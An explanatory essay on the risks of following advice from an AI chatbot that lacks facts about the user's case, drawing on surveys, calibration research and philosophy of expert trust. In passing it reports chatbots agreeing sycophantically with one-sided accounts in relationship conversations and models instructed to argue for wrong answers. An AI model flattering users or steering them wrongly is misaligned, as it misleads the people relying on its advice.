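# Relying on an AI advisor that has a narrow view of the situation

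## What does it mean to depend on an advisor with a narrow view?

An AI advisor has a narrow view when it lacks facts about the case it is advising on, however much it knows about the subject. Suppose a person with a sore knee asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is a reasonable choice for a few days, gives the usual dose and suggests taking it with food. That answer is sound for most people who send that message, but this person takes a blood thinner, and combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. They did not mention the blood thinner because it did not occur to them that it was relevant to their question.

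The person knows that they take a blood thinner but not that it matters when taking ibuprofen. The chatbot had learned about the interaction between the two drugs in training and would have warned them if the blood thinner had come up, but neither of them mentioned it. Everything the chatbot wrote about ibuprofen in general matches what a pharmacy textbook would say.

Many people ask chatbots questions like this. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 20% use them for medical advice. A later Pew survey, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), asked about eight specific health purposes. It found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of them, 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help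 decide whether to see a doctor.

People ask chatbots for advice about more than health. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, drew a sample of conversations in March and April 2026 and used an automated classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. It found about 38,000, or roughly 6% of the sample. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), 27% of these concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Claude's users are a small and probably unusual group, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

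### Dependence, reliance and trust

Epistemic dependence means relying on another's judgment about something one cannot check, either at all or in practice. In daily life, the second kind is more common. The person with the knee could phone a pharmacist or read the leaflet in the box, but at eleven at night they will probably do neither and rely on the chatbot's judgment.

People have long depended on doctors and encyclopedias in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have, accepts such dependence provided that the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. The company is describing an aim for its own product, which is no evidence that the product meets it. The standard is still useful, though it leaves open whether the person must also understand the advice.

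Reliance is acting on advice, which here means taking the tablets. Trust is an attitude towards the source, such as a feeling that the chatbot is competent and on one's side. A person may follow a chatbot they distrust because no clinic is open, or admire one and never do what it suggests. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with a large language model (the kind of system behind current chatbots, trained on a great deal of text to produce text), and then answered those five again. The change in their answers measured reliance, and a survey at the end measured trust.

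Overreliance means following advice that one should have rejected or checked. The term does not necessarily imply blame. The person with the knee problem overrelied because their case called for a check, even though nothing they could see indicated this.

"Calibration" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Confidence calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated advisor says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on an advisor matches the advisor's reliability in that kind of case.

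A narrow view can ruin a user's trust calibration without affecting the advisor's confidence calibration. A chatbot that very confidently says yes to the ibuprofen question may be right for nearly everyone who asks, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But the answer gives the person on the blood thinner no sign that they are an exception. Even if they have had years of good answers about what drugs do, that record is little evidence that the next answer will be right for someone taking their medicines.

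People would normally correct their trust in an advisor through ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards, from another source, whether the advice was right. Jones and colleagues instructed some models always to argue for the correct answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently right advisor 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, they went along with the right advisor 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. The researchers concluded that without this feedback, a good record gave an advisor no advantage.

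An experimenter can reveal the answers to quiz questions within minutes. But a person who has a stomach bleed three weeks after a course of ibuprofen may never connect it with the chatbot's advice. If nobody recognises that the advice was wrong, it is an undetected error.

### General and situational knowledge

General knowledge is what an advisor knows about a subject, such as which drugs interact, and situational knowledge is what it knows about the particular case, such as which drugs this person takes. A chatbot gets its general knowledge mostly from training, and its situational knowledge from the conversation and any documents, records or notes from earlier chats that the person has let it read. An advisor has a narrow view when it lacks situational knowledge that bears on its advice. Every advisor is missing nearly all the facts about the person it advises, but most of them don't affect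 the advice. For example, a chatbot doesn't need a list of someone's medicines to help them with a phone contract.

More general knowledge does not make up for missing facts about the situation. An advisor that knew all of pharmacology still could not deduce from a question about a knee that the patient takes a blood thinner, though it could use its knowledge to decide which facts to look for. Context seeking means asking for or looking up the facts needed before giving advice. An advisor that knows the subject thoroughly but never does this can have as narrow a view as a much weaker one.

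Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested whether advice that seems safe for a generic user is also safe for a particular one. They asked three chatbot models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) health and finance questions that contained no personal details. Another language model then scored the safety of each response twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular user whose profile it could read. For highly vulnerable users, who had several compounding problems such as debt, isolation or chronic illness, the average score fell from 5 (safe) without the profile to 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it. For users with few vulnerabilities, it stayed about the same or rose slightly.

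The responses were the same in both rounds, so the drop in score came from the case rather than the advice. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because no panel of doctors or financial advisors validated the judging model's scores, but scores fell for all three chatbot models in both subjects.

### Four ways a view can be narrow

The ibuprofen case shows the simplest kind of narrow view, in which relevant facts never come up in the conversation. This seems to be common. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations. A language model rated the answers first in isolation and then against a profile of what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated safe in isolation were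 rated unsafe for that user when the profile was included.

Fitness advice moved the most, from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest. This makes sense because heavy lifting suits a healthy adult but may injure someone with a history of surgery. The volunteers do not represent their countries and the judge was not a clinician, so the figure measures apparent risk, not injuries. These users had typed the relevant fact into ChatGPT, but in a different conversation. Other people withhold facts on purpose. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 26% of Americans who use chatbots for health would be uncomfortable sharing personal health information with one.

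A view can also be narrow in time. Developers train a model on text up to some date, and the model has no record of later events unless it searches the web or someone tells it. Suppose a legislature lengthens the notice a landlord must give, and a month later a tenant asks a model about the notice period and gets the old figure. The law in force on the day the tenant has to act is one of the facts of their case, although one could also call this a gap in general knowledge, because the statute is the same for every tenant.

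An advisor also has a narrow view of disputes, because it hears from only one party. For example, someone might describe a partner's behaviour and ask whether the partner is manipulating them. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. Telling the story more carefully would not fix this, because the user may not know the missing facts, such as what the partner was thinking or what was said in a conversation when the user was not present.

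Anthropic's classifier also detected sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Sycophancy is a separate problem from a narrow view, since an advisor that isn't sycophantic may still have heard only one side. But Anthropic suspects that the two make each other worse, because a one-sided account makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when the user pushes back.

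Finally, the advisor may never see the results of its earlier advice. A chatbot suggests squats for a sore knee, the knee swells, and the person gives up on the exercises. If they start a new conversation a month later without mentioning the squats, the chatbot may well suggest them again. A family doctor would have seen the knee at the next appointment. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation in its own research, since transcripts show little about how people acted after the conversation.

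### What a narrow view is not

Bad advice can have causes other than a narrow view. Supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the advice improves helps to tell them apart. If the chatbot warns against ibuprofen once it is told about the blood thinner, its view had been narrow.

Low ability is a different problem from a narrow view. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, found that the models based their recommendations mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance. The rest of the client's situation made little difference, even though age, income, the time until the client needs the money and how quickly they might have to withdraw it all affect what is suitable. A retired client who claims to like risk, for example, may be in no position to take any. Giving such an advisor a fuller description achieves little, because it makes poor use of the description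 it already has. The two problems can look the same to the client, but supplying the missing fact corrects a narrow view, while low ability calls for a different advisor.

Invented facts are wrong for everybody. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a health chatbot gave 477 participants false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The falsehoods were part of the experiment, but language models also produce false statements unprompted. Anyone with a decent reference work can refute the ginger claim, because it is false whatever the details of a patient's case. A reference work would not refute the ibuprofen answer, which is a good part of why errors from a narrow view are hard to catch.

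Giving more facts to an advisor with bad intent can make matters worse. An advisor that serves someone else's ends, say by steering people towards a product, can use each personal detail to make its case more persuasive. Jones and colleagues created a mild version of this in the laboratory by instructing models to argue for wrong answers. The models had the whole question and misled people because of their instructions. Anthropic similarly traces most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge (including knowledge of the context), or a lack of the wisdom needed to act well on good values and sound knowledge. Real cases can mix these causes, as the relationship conversations do.

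### What the person might need to understand

An "adequate understanding" of advice can mean understanding the subject, the reasons for this particular advice, or the advisor's limits. Asking for such an understanding before people follow advice sounds sensible, but in the ibuprofen case the three meanings would require people to know very different things.

Understanding the subject, in this case how ibuprofen and blood thinners act on the body, would have prevented the mistake. It would also have made much of the advice unnecessary, and people ask for advice largely because they lack this sort of knowledge.

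Understanding the chatbot's reasons for saying yes would mean knowing that ibuprofen reduces inflammation, that an inflamed knee hurts, and that a few days at the usual dose is safe for most adults. The person could understand all of this and still take the tablets. An explanation built from the facts the advisor has will not normally reveal the one it lacks, unless the advisor states its assumptions, such as that the person takes no other medicine.

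A person who understood the chatbot's limits would know that it had seen only one sentence about a knee. This takes no knowledge of pharmacology, and it gives the person a reason to list their medicines or ask what else the chatbot needs to know, but it does not tell them which facts to mention. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question. They chose the facts either by how likely ordinary users said they were to disclose them or by how professionals rated their relevance to safe advice. Neither selection fully closed the gap between the score for a generic user and the score for the actual one.

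## When is it reasonable to follow advice one cannot check?

Most people hold most of their beliefs about medicine, law or car engines because someone told them. A long tradition in philosophy treats such beliefs as second-rate, on the grounds that a rational person thinks for themselves and believes only what they have evidence for. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that this ideal is unrealistic and that trying to live up to it makes people's beliefs worse.

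### Hardwig's argument

Suppose a cancer researcher has studied laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, and has good evidence that it does not work. A layperson has never seen the studies but has good reason to believe that the researcher did the research needed to find out. According to Hardwig, the layperson then has good reason to believe that laetrile does not work.

The layperson's reason for believing the researcher about laetrile is an odd one, because it is evidence that the researcher knows the subject rather than evidence about the drug. Learning that the researcher has studied laetrile does not strengthen the case against it. If the researcher is relying on a colleague's word, the chain must still end with someone who holds the evidence.

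Hardwig then considers a layperson in the weakest possible position, who has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the results, and may not even understand them. He thinks the layperson's belief is still rational, mainly because denying this has an absurd consequence. A complex society knows far more than any one member can learn, so if people needed their own evidence for a belief to be rational, their beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more.

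Hardwig claims that laypeople usually ought to defer to experts. A patient should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up a little. They may raise an objection, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it is a good one. Hardwig makes an exception when there is reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He also grants that a layperson may have no way to decide when the best experts disagree, and that someone can have good reasons to believe an expert who has no good reasons for their own view.

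In the ibuprofen case, the chatbot has good grounds for claiming that a few days of ibuprofen is safe for most adults, but poor grounds for claiming that it is safe for this person. Hardwig's argument covers a claim only if the advisor has done the inquiry that the claim calls for. An inquiry into what one patient can safely take includes finding out what else they take. Hardwig gives the example of a service station attendant who tells him his oil is fine. He believes the attendant, who is no expert, because the attendant has checked the oil. A chatbot has not made that check, though it may know more about engines than any attendant.

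The person with the sore knee could not judge the pharmacology, but they could see that the chatbot had not asked them any questions. This was some evidence that it had not looked into their case, but it was not conclusive, because a pharmacist who needed to know about other medicines would have asked, and the person might reasonably have expected the same of a chatbot.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

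Hardwig gives the layperson little basis for choosing whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that this makes reliance on experts look blind, and tried to show how a novice could have grounds for believing one expert over another. In one of his examples, someone rests in a parked car with their eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It is reasonable to believe him until the listener opens their eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold, because however much he knows about cars, he cannot see the ones he is describing.

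Goldman, writing about human experts, lists five things a novice can consider: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, how others rate the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Bell points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that people now also have to decide which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on, although philosophers developed most of the relevant concepts with humans in mind.

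A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only an expert can tell whether they are true. When two experts disagree, the novice can still notice if one answers every objection and the other has no reply. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign of expertise, because coaching and practice can produce them. They are hardly a sign at all with a chatbot, which writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. But people can check some of the premises in advice about their own lives. If a chatbot writes that ibuprofen is fine for someone who takes no other medicines, the reader knows better than any expert whether they take any.

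Agreement among experts seems like stronger evidence, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is. Let $H$ be the claim in question, and let $X(H)$ and $Y(H)$ mean that advisors X and Y endorse it. Once X has endorsed the claim, Y's endorsement should multiply the novice's odds on it by

$$\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \text{not-}H)}$$

How strongly Y's agreement supports X's claim depends on the chance that Y would agree if the claim were true, divided by the chance that Y would agree if it were false. A guru's devoted followers would agree either way, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement doesn't support the claim, however many of them there are.

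Suppose the person with the sore knee sends the same message to a second chatbot. If the tablets are safe for them, it will say yes, say, 95 times out of 100. If the blood thinner makes the tablets unsafe, it will still say yes 95 times out of 100, because the message doesn't mention the blood thinner. The ratio of these two rates is 1, so a second yes doesn't change the odds that the tablets are safe, even if a different company built the second chatbot and trained it on different text. A pharmacist who asks about other medicines might say yes 95 times out of 100 in the safe case and 5 times in the unsafe one, so the pharmacist's yes would multiply those odds by 19. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's general principle that opinions which are not independent add no weight, and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The chatbot example doesn't seem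 to depend on that principle, though, because both chatbots read the same incomplete message and would be as likely to say yes if the tablets were unsafe as if they were safe.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, because established experts certify that someone has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. Credentials can mislead, and he cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which questions the expertise behind the field's many credentials. A chatbot's closest equivalent is its scores on professional exams and other tests. Good scores are evidence of general knowledge, but a doctor's licence also reflects training in taking a patient's history, which a written exam may not test.

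Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations. AI companies have commercial interests too. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that the model is central to the company's commercial success, and users of any commercial chatbot have reason to be wary when its advice flatters them or leads to a purchase. But a chatbot with no commercial interest could have given the same answer about the knee.

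Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can use. A novice can sometimes assess them without expertise, because a claim that only experts can evaluate now may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that they know something. This works for a chatbot's advice about a stalling car, because the car either starts running properly or it doesn't, but less well for the advice about ibuprofen, because the person may never find out whether it was right.

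### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even with good evidence that an advisor is reliable, a person has to decide what to do with their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's work on authority, argued that an authority's verdict should replace those reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers what this view would mean for AI and then argues against it.

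The main argument for replacing one's own judgment with an advisor's is accuracy. Suppose an advisor gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a person alone gets 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the advisor will be right on 27 of those. If the person always follows the advisor, they get 90 right, but if they stick to their own view in a random half of the disagreements, they get 80.

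But people can do better than picking at random. Suppose four of the advisor's ten mistakes happen because it lacks a fact the person has, and the person can tell when this is so. If they overrule the advisor in only those four cases, they get 94 right. Lange's first objection to replacement is similarly that an authority may not have considered every reason available to a non-expert. He thinks AI makes the problem worse, because a system's good record encourages users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. He also objects that when a system gives only a verdict, someone who lets it replace their own reasons ends up with none.

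Lange proposes that an AI system's output should count as one reason among others. But his rule is to defer to a system with proven reliability unless the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. Since the user defers in all other cases, the rule is closer to replacing the user's own judgment than "one reason among others" suggests.

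Now suppose the person with the sore knee remembers hearing that blood thinners and painkillers can be a bad mix. On a strict reading of the replacement view, they should put this worry aside because the chatbot has said yes. A defender of the view could reply that the chatbot's answer has no authority over a case that was never described to it. Under Lange's rule, they should hold off and either give the chatbot the new information or weigh it against the answer themselves. The first is probably better, because they know what they take but not how the drugs interact. Hardwig would agree, because he thinks the layperson may raise the objection but the expert has to judge it.

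In the original case, however, the blood thinner gives the person no reason to doubt the answer, so the exception for reasons the system did not consider does not apply. If the chatbot otherwise qualifies for deference, both views imply that the person should take the tablets. Neither view helps unless the chatbot asks about other medicines or the person routinely lists them.

Lange doubts that many current systems qualify. He thinks the closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results. He also adopts a definition on which someone is an authority only in a particular domain, and only if they are in a much better position there than the person deferring to them. By that definition, a chatbot may be an authority on pharmacology but not on what medication its user took this morning.

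### Opaque systems and accountable people

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) raises a different worry, that many AI systems reach their results in ways nobody fully understands. She writes about scientific research, where people already depend heavily on work they cannot check. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it had been worked out. Koskinen is convinced by the widely held view that such dependence is acceptable only because researchers can trust each other, and because training, peer review and other controls give them grounds for that trust.

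Trust, in a demanding sense, is different from reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but only someone who can answer for their actions can betray trust. Scientists can use instruments they don't understand because someone else understands them and takes responsibility for them.

Koskinen argues that AI breaks this chain. She borrows Paul Humphreys's idea of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if the limits of the human mind prevent them from ever knowing everything relevant about how it works. Many machine-learning systems are opaque in this way even to their developers. In one of her examples, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that makes image classifiers identify a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it, and it is not entirely clear why the patch works. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full responsibility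 for a system that no one fully understands.

Koskinen discusses Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's view that scientists may rely on a simulation without understanding how it works if testing, past use and expert knowledge show that its results are consistently reliable. She accepts that this describes how scientists work, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

*Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, uses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, to argue that relying on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust. Whether it is reasonable to rely on the system depends on whether tests have compellingly established its reliability "for a given context", and whether the researchers who ran the tests deserve trust. Those researchers are accountable for the testing but need not understand every step inside the system. *The Epistemology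 of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge, and that scientific knowledge can therefore be strongly opaque.

The reply seems right about when to rely on a system. Drug companies are responsible for medicines whose workings they only partly understand, and if responsibility required full understanding, AI developers could escape it by building systems that nobody understands. Opacity also has little to do with the ibuprofen mistake, because a fully transparent chatbot would still have lacked the information about the blood thinner.

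### Can anyone specify the context?

The reply depends heavily on the phrase "for a given context". AlphaFold2 always does the same kind of task, predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in laboratories and identify which kinds of protein it predicts well.

Testers might define the context as "questions about common painkillers" and find that a chatbot is right 98% of the time. That figure would combine people for whom the standard answer is safe with people for whom it is dangerous. Kempermann and colleagues found this sort of gap between generic and particular users. If testers narrowed the context to "questions about painkillers from people over 60 who take a blood thinner and don't mention it", the figure would probably be much worse. But the person asking would not know to look it up, because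 anyone who knew they belonged to that group would mention the blood thinner.

Some kinds of advice can be made more like AlphaFold2's task. If a service requires people to enter every medicine they take and tells them only whether any of these interact, testers can measure how often it is right given a complete list. Users can also tell whether that measurement applies to them, since they know whether their list is complete. It is much harder to see how this would work for someone who asks whether to leave their job or their marriage, because there is no complete list of what matters and often no agreed right answer to test against. People asking such questions can therefore infer little about their own case from a general reliability figure.

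### Right by luck

Anthropic's constitution treats trust in advice one cannot check as reasonable when the source is reliable and the trust is sensitive to how reliable it is. For example, one might trust an encyclopedia that one has good reason to expect to be accurate.

A second person sends the same message about a sore knee. They also take a daily tablet they don't mention, but theirs is a hay fever medicine that is safe to take with ibuprofen. The chatbot says yes, and this time it is right, although it had no more information about this person than about the one on the blood thinner.

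Whether the chatbot was a reliable source depends on which group of users we consider. It is reliable across everyone who sends that message, but less reliable for those who take another medicine and don't mention it. One correct answer doesn't settle which group's reliability applies. The second condition is easier to judge. If this person would have taken the ibuprofen however unreliable the chatbot was for people like them, their trust didn't depend on its reliability. Although they came to no harm, they made the decision in exactly the same way as the person who was harmed.

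People can also be lucky in their choice of source. Someone who believes anything a chatbot says, and happens to use an excellent one, meets the first condition but fails the second. A person can also rely on a service reasonably, by choosing a well-tested one and telling it everything it asks for, and still get one of its rare wrong answers.

Few readers test an encyclopedia themselves. They rely on its reputation, which depends on editors and reviewers. Anthropic similarly writes of an "epistemic ecosystem" in which people's trust in AI responds to whether it is warranted. Reviewers and published tests could provide much of the same guidance for chatbots, though whether people's trust does follow reliability is a question for experiments. But public ratings describe how a chatbot performs for people in general, so they can't show someone who forgot to mention a medicine they take that they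 should trust that particular answer less.

The advisor can reduce this problem even without more information. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and to treat its response as a policy for all of them. This guidance is mostly about requests that some people might misuse, but it applies equally to the question about the knee. Some of the people asking about ibuprofen will be on blood thinners, so a good answer for the whole group would say who should not take it. With that warning, both people in the example could have checked whether it applied to them, and the second would not have had to rely on luck.

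### Moral advice

Suppose a woman learns that her mother has secretly cut her brother out of her will. She asks a chatbot whether she should tell him, and it correctly says yes. She tells him, trusting the chatbot without knowing why its answer is right. Few people would mind this if her question had been about drug interactions, but many philosophers think that moral questions are different.

One argument is that acting well involves more than doing the right thing. If she tells her brother only because a chatbot said she should, she isn't responding to what makes it right to tell him, such as his right to know or the fact that he is about to give up his flat because he expects a house. When he asks why she went behind their mother's back, she won't be able to explain. She will also be no better prepared the next time a relative asks her to keep a secret.

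It is also harder to establish that anyone is a moral expert. Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and in a footnote he refers to separate work in which he treats moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. So his case for deferring to a doctor can't simply be carried over to ethics. Track records, which Goldman considers the best evidence of expertise, are also hard to obtain in ethics, because there is usually no point at which everyone can see that a moral verdict was correct.

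On the other side, the brother's interests matter more than the quality of his sister's reasoning. If she knows she is angry with him and judges badly when angry, it may be more responsible to take advice from someone calmer than to trust her own judgement. People often ask friends for this kind of help, and asking can show that they care about doing right. A ban on moral deference would also do the most harm to people with the worst judgement. Much moral disagreement also depends on ordinary facts, such as whether the brother could contest the will, and deferring on these is no more objectionable than deferring in medicine.

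Both sides have a point, but they are mostly answering different questions. If she has good reason to think the advice is right and she must act today, she should follow it, though she would still be better off understanding it. Anthropic's constitution leans towards understanding. The company wants Claude to help people reflect "in ways they would endorse, including about ethics", but accepts that this may sometimes have to be balanced against more straightforward help. The issue will become more important if AI systems come to understand ethics better than people do, a possibility the constitution also raises.

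In practice she can often have both, because people can usually follow moral reasons, unlike pharmacology. Asking for the reasons may also reveal a mistaken assumption. Suppose the chatbot says her brother deserves to know because he is counting on the house, but she knows he told their mother years ago that he didn't want it. She has then found a fact the chatbot lacked, which may change its advice.

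## How can sound reasoning produce bad advice when a fact is missing?

An advisor can reason flawlessly from what it knows and still harm the person who asked. A small model of the question about ibuprofen and the sore knee shows how this happens. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The ibuprofen question in numbers

Suppose many people send a chatbot the same message, asking whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen is worth +1 (a few days of less pain) to someone who doesn't take a blood thinner, and −10 to someone who does. The −10 is an average, since most people on blood thinners would come to no harm but a few would bleed badly. Resting the knee and taking nothing instead is worth 0 to everyone.

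Let $p$ be the share of senders who take a blood thinner. If the chatbot recommends ibuprofen to all of them, the average result, or expected value, is

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-10) = 1 - 11p$$

This is above zero when $p$ is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. Because the messages are identical, the chatbot has no basis for recommending ibuprofen to some senders and rest to others. It does best on average by recommending ibuprofen to everyone if fewer than 9.1% of them take a blood thinner, and advising everyone to rest if more do.

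The danger is real, although its size in this example is invented. The European Society of Cardiology reported research in which people taking an anticoagulant (blood thinner) had double the risk of an internal bleed if they also took a painkiller of the same type as ibuprofen. A review for prescribers, *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, describes avoiding these painkillers as central to prevention.

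### What silence means

Suppose 1,000 people ask about ibuprofen and 100 of them take a blood thinner. Sixty of those 100 mention it, and the chatbot tells them to avoid ibuprofen. The other 940 send only the question, and 40 of them (4.3%) take a blood thinner. Recommending ibuprofen to these 940 has an expected value of +0.53, so it is the best advice the chatbot can give them, even though it is wrong for 40 of them.

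If none of the 100 people taking a blood thinner mentioned it, all 1,000 people would send the same question. Ibuprofen would then have an expected value of −0.1, because 10% of them would lose 10 and the other 90% would gain 1. The best advice would be to rest. The advice changes only because more people leave out the blood thinner, since the drugs, the patients and the wording of the question stay the same. The tipping point comes when 90 of the 100 don't mention it, because 90 losses of 10 cancel out 900 gains of 1.

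Silence about a blood thinner is therefore evidence that the sender doesn't take one, and it is stronger evidence the less often people who take one leave it out. If they leave it out 40% of the time, and everyone else has nothing to mention, silence multiplies the odds that the sender takes one by 0.4. The odds fall from 1:9 to 0.4:9, which is the 4.3% probability given above.

*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, examines when it is safe to take information at face value, without considering how it came to be revealed. One of its examples is the Monty Hall puzzle. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door to reveal a goat and then offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two thirds of the time, because the contestant's first choice is still right only a third of the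 time. A contestant who took the goat at face value would conclude that the car was equally likely to be behind either closed door. That would be correct if the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to find a goat.

Grünwald and Halpern show that taking a message at face value works only if the sender was equally likely to send it in every situation it fits. The bare question about ibuprofen doesn't meet this condition, because people on a blood thinner send it 40% of the time and other people always do. A chatbot that took the question at face value would keep its estimate of the chance that the person is on a blood thinner at 10% and recommend rest, which is the wrong advice for the 940 people who send the question, as a group.

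The chatbot's developer also can't work out the right correction by counting messages. In the example, 6% of people mention a blood thinner. That figure would also be 6% if 15% of people took one and only 40% of those said so. Then 9.6% of the people who didn't mention a blood thinner would be taking one, and the better advice would be to rest.

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. Grünwald and Halpern describe a trial that measures patients' blood pressure before and after treatment. The simplest assumption is that the drug works the same way in patients who drop out as in those who stay, but researchers can't test this with the trial data. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which doctors judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different from the effect on those who stayed.

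Estimating how often people omit a fact therefore requires information from outside the conversation. For example, researchers could compare a sample of users' messages with those users' prescription records. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for cases in which nobody knows how the information was selected. In the ibuprofen model, a cautious advisor might assume that nobody who takes a blood thinner mentions it, and so recommend rest. If 60% of them do mention it, this caution leaves the silent group worse off by an average of 0.53.

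### Why good calibration does not protect the individual

Suppose again that 60% of people on a blood thinner mention it, and that the chatbot tells each of the other 940 people that it is 95.7% sure ibuprofen is safe for them. The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, because ibuprofen is safe for 900 of the 940, or 95.7%. But the other 40 are on a blood thinner, and they get the same answer even though ibuprofen isn't safe for any of them.

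Dawid (2014) gives a similar weather example in *On Individual Risk*. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is well calibrated in a place where it rains every other day. So is a forecaster with a crystal ball, who announces either 0% or 100% and is always right. Dawid concludes that an individual's risk is relative to the information the forecaster uses. With more information, people who had the same estimate will get different ones, but these will still average to the original. In the ibuprofen model, learning who takes a blood thinner replaces a 4.3% chance for everyone with 100% for 40 people and 0% for the other 900.

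Machine-learning researchers call the error that comes from averaging over different cases "grouping loss". *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates it with a system that predicts a 50% chance of heads. The system may have identified a fair coin, or it may be averaging over two coins with opposite biases that it can't tell apart. *Beyond calibration* (2022) points out that patients with the same calibrated score could include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. Testers can detect calibration error by comparing predictions with outcomes, but it is difficult to establish that grouping loss is small.

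A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that without it, a system that predicts disease could be well calibrated for the general population but badly calibrated for a small group of patients with a certain medical history. Multicalibration can help if the system has access to that history, but it can't help the 40 people on a blood thinner, because nothing in their messages distinguishes them from the other 900. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) notes that calibration on every individual case is often impossible unless the forecaster adds some randomness.

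Calibration is still useful to someone who has no other information. Gopalan and Hu give the example of carrying an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and not having one in the rain means a loss of 0.9, carrying one minimizes the expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. The same rule is best for a person who relies solely on a calibrated forecast, even a crude one. Likewise, someone who knew only that ibuprofen was safe for 95.7% of people who sent their message would be right to take it, given the payoffs in the model. The person on the blood thinner knows more than that, but doesn't know that the extra information matters.

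### What a question is worth

The chatbot could simply ask whether the person takes a blood thinner. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a classic source for the method of deciding whether a question like this is worthwhile. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out with the answer than without it. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$,

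$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a\mid y)-\max_a \text{EU}(a)$$

Here $a$ is a piece of advice the chatbot could give and $\text{EU}$ is its expected value. The formula averages the expected value of the best advice after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, and subtracts the expected value of the best advice without asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for AI systems. The system subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each question and asks the one with the highest result. It stops and gives its advice once no question's value exceeds its penalty.

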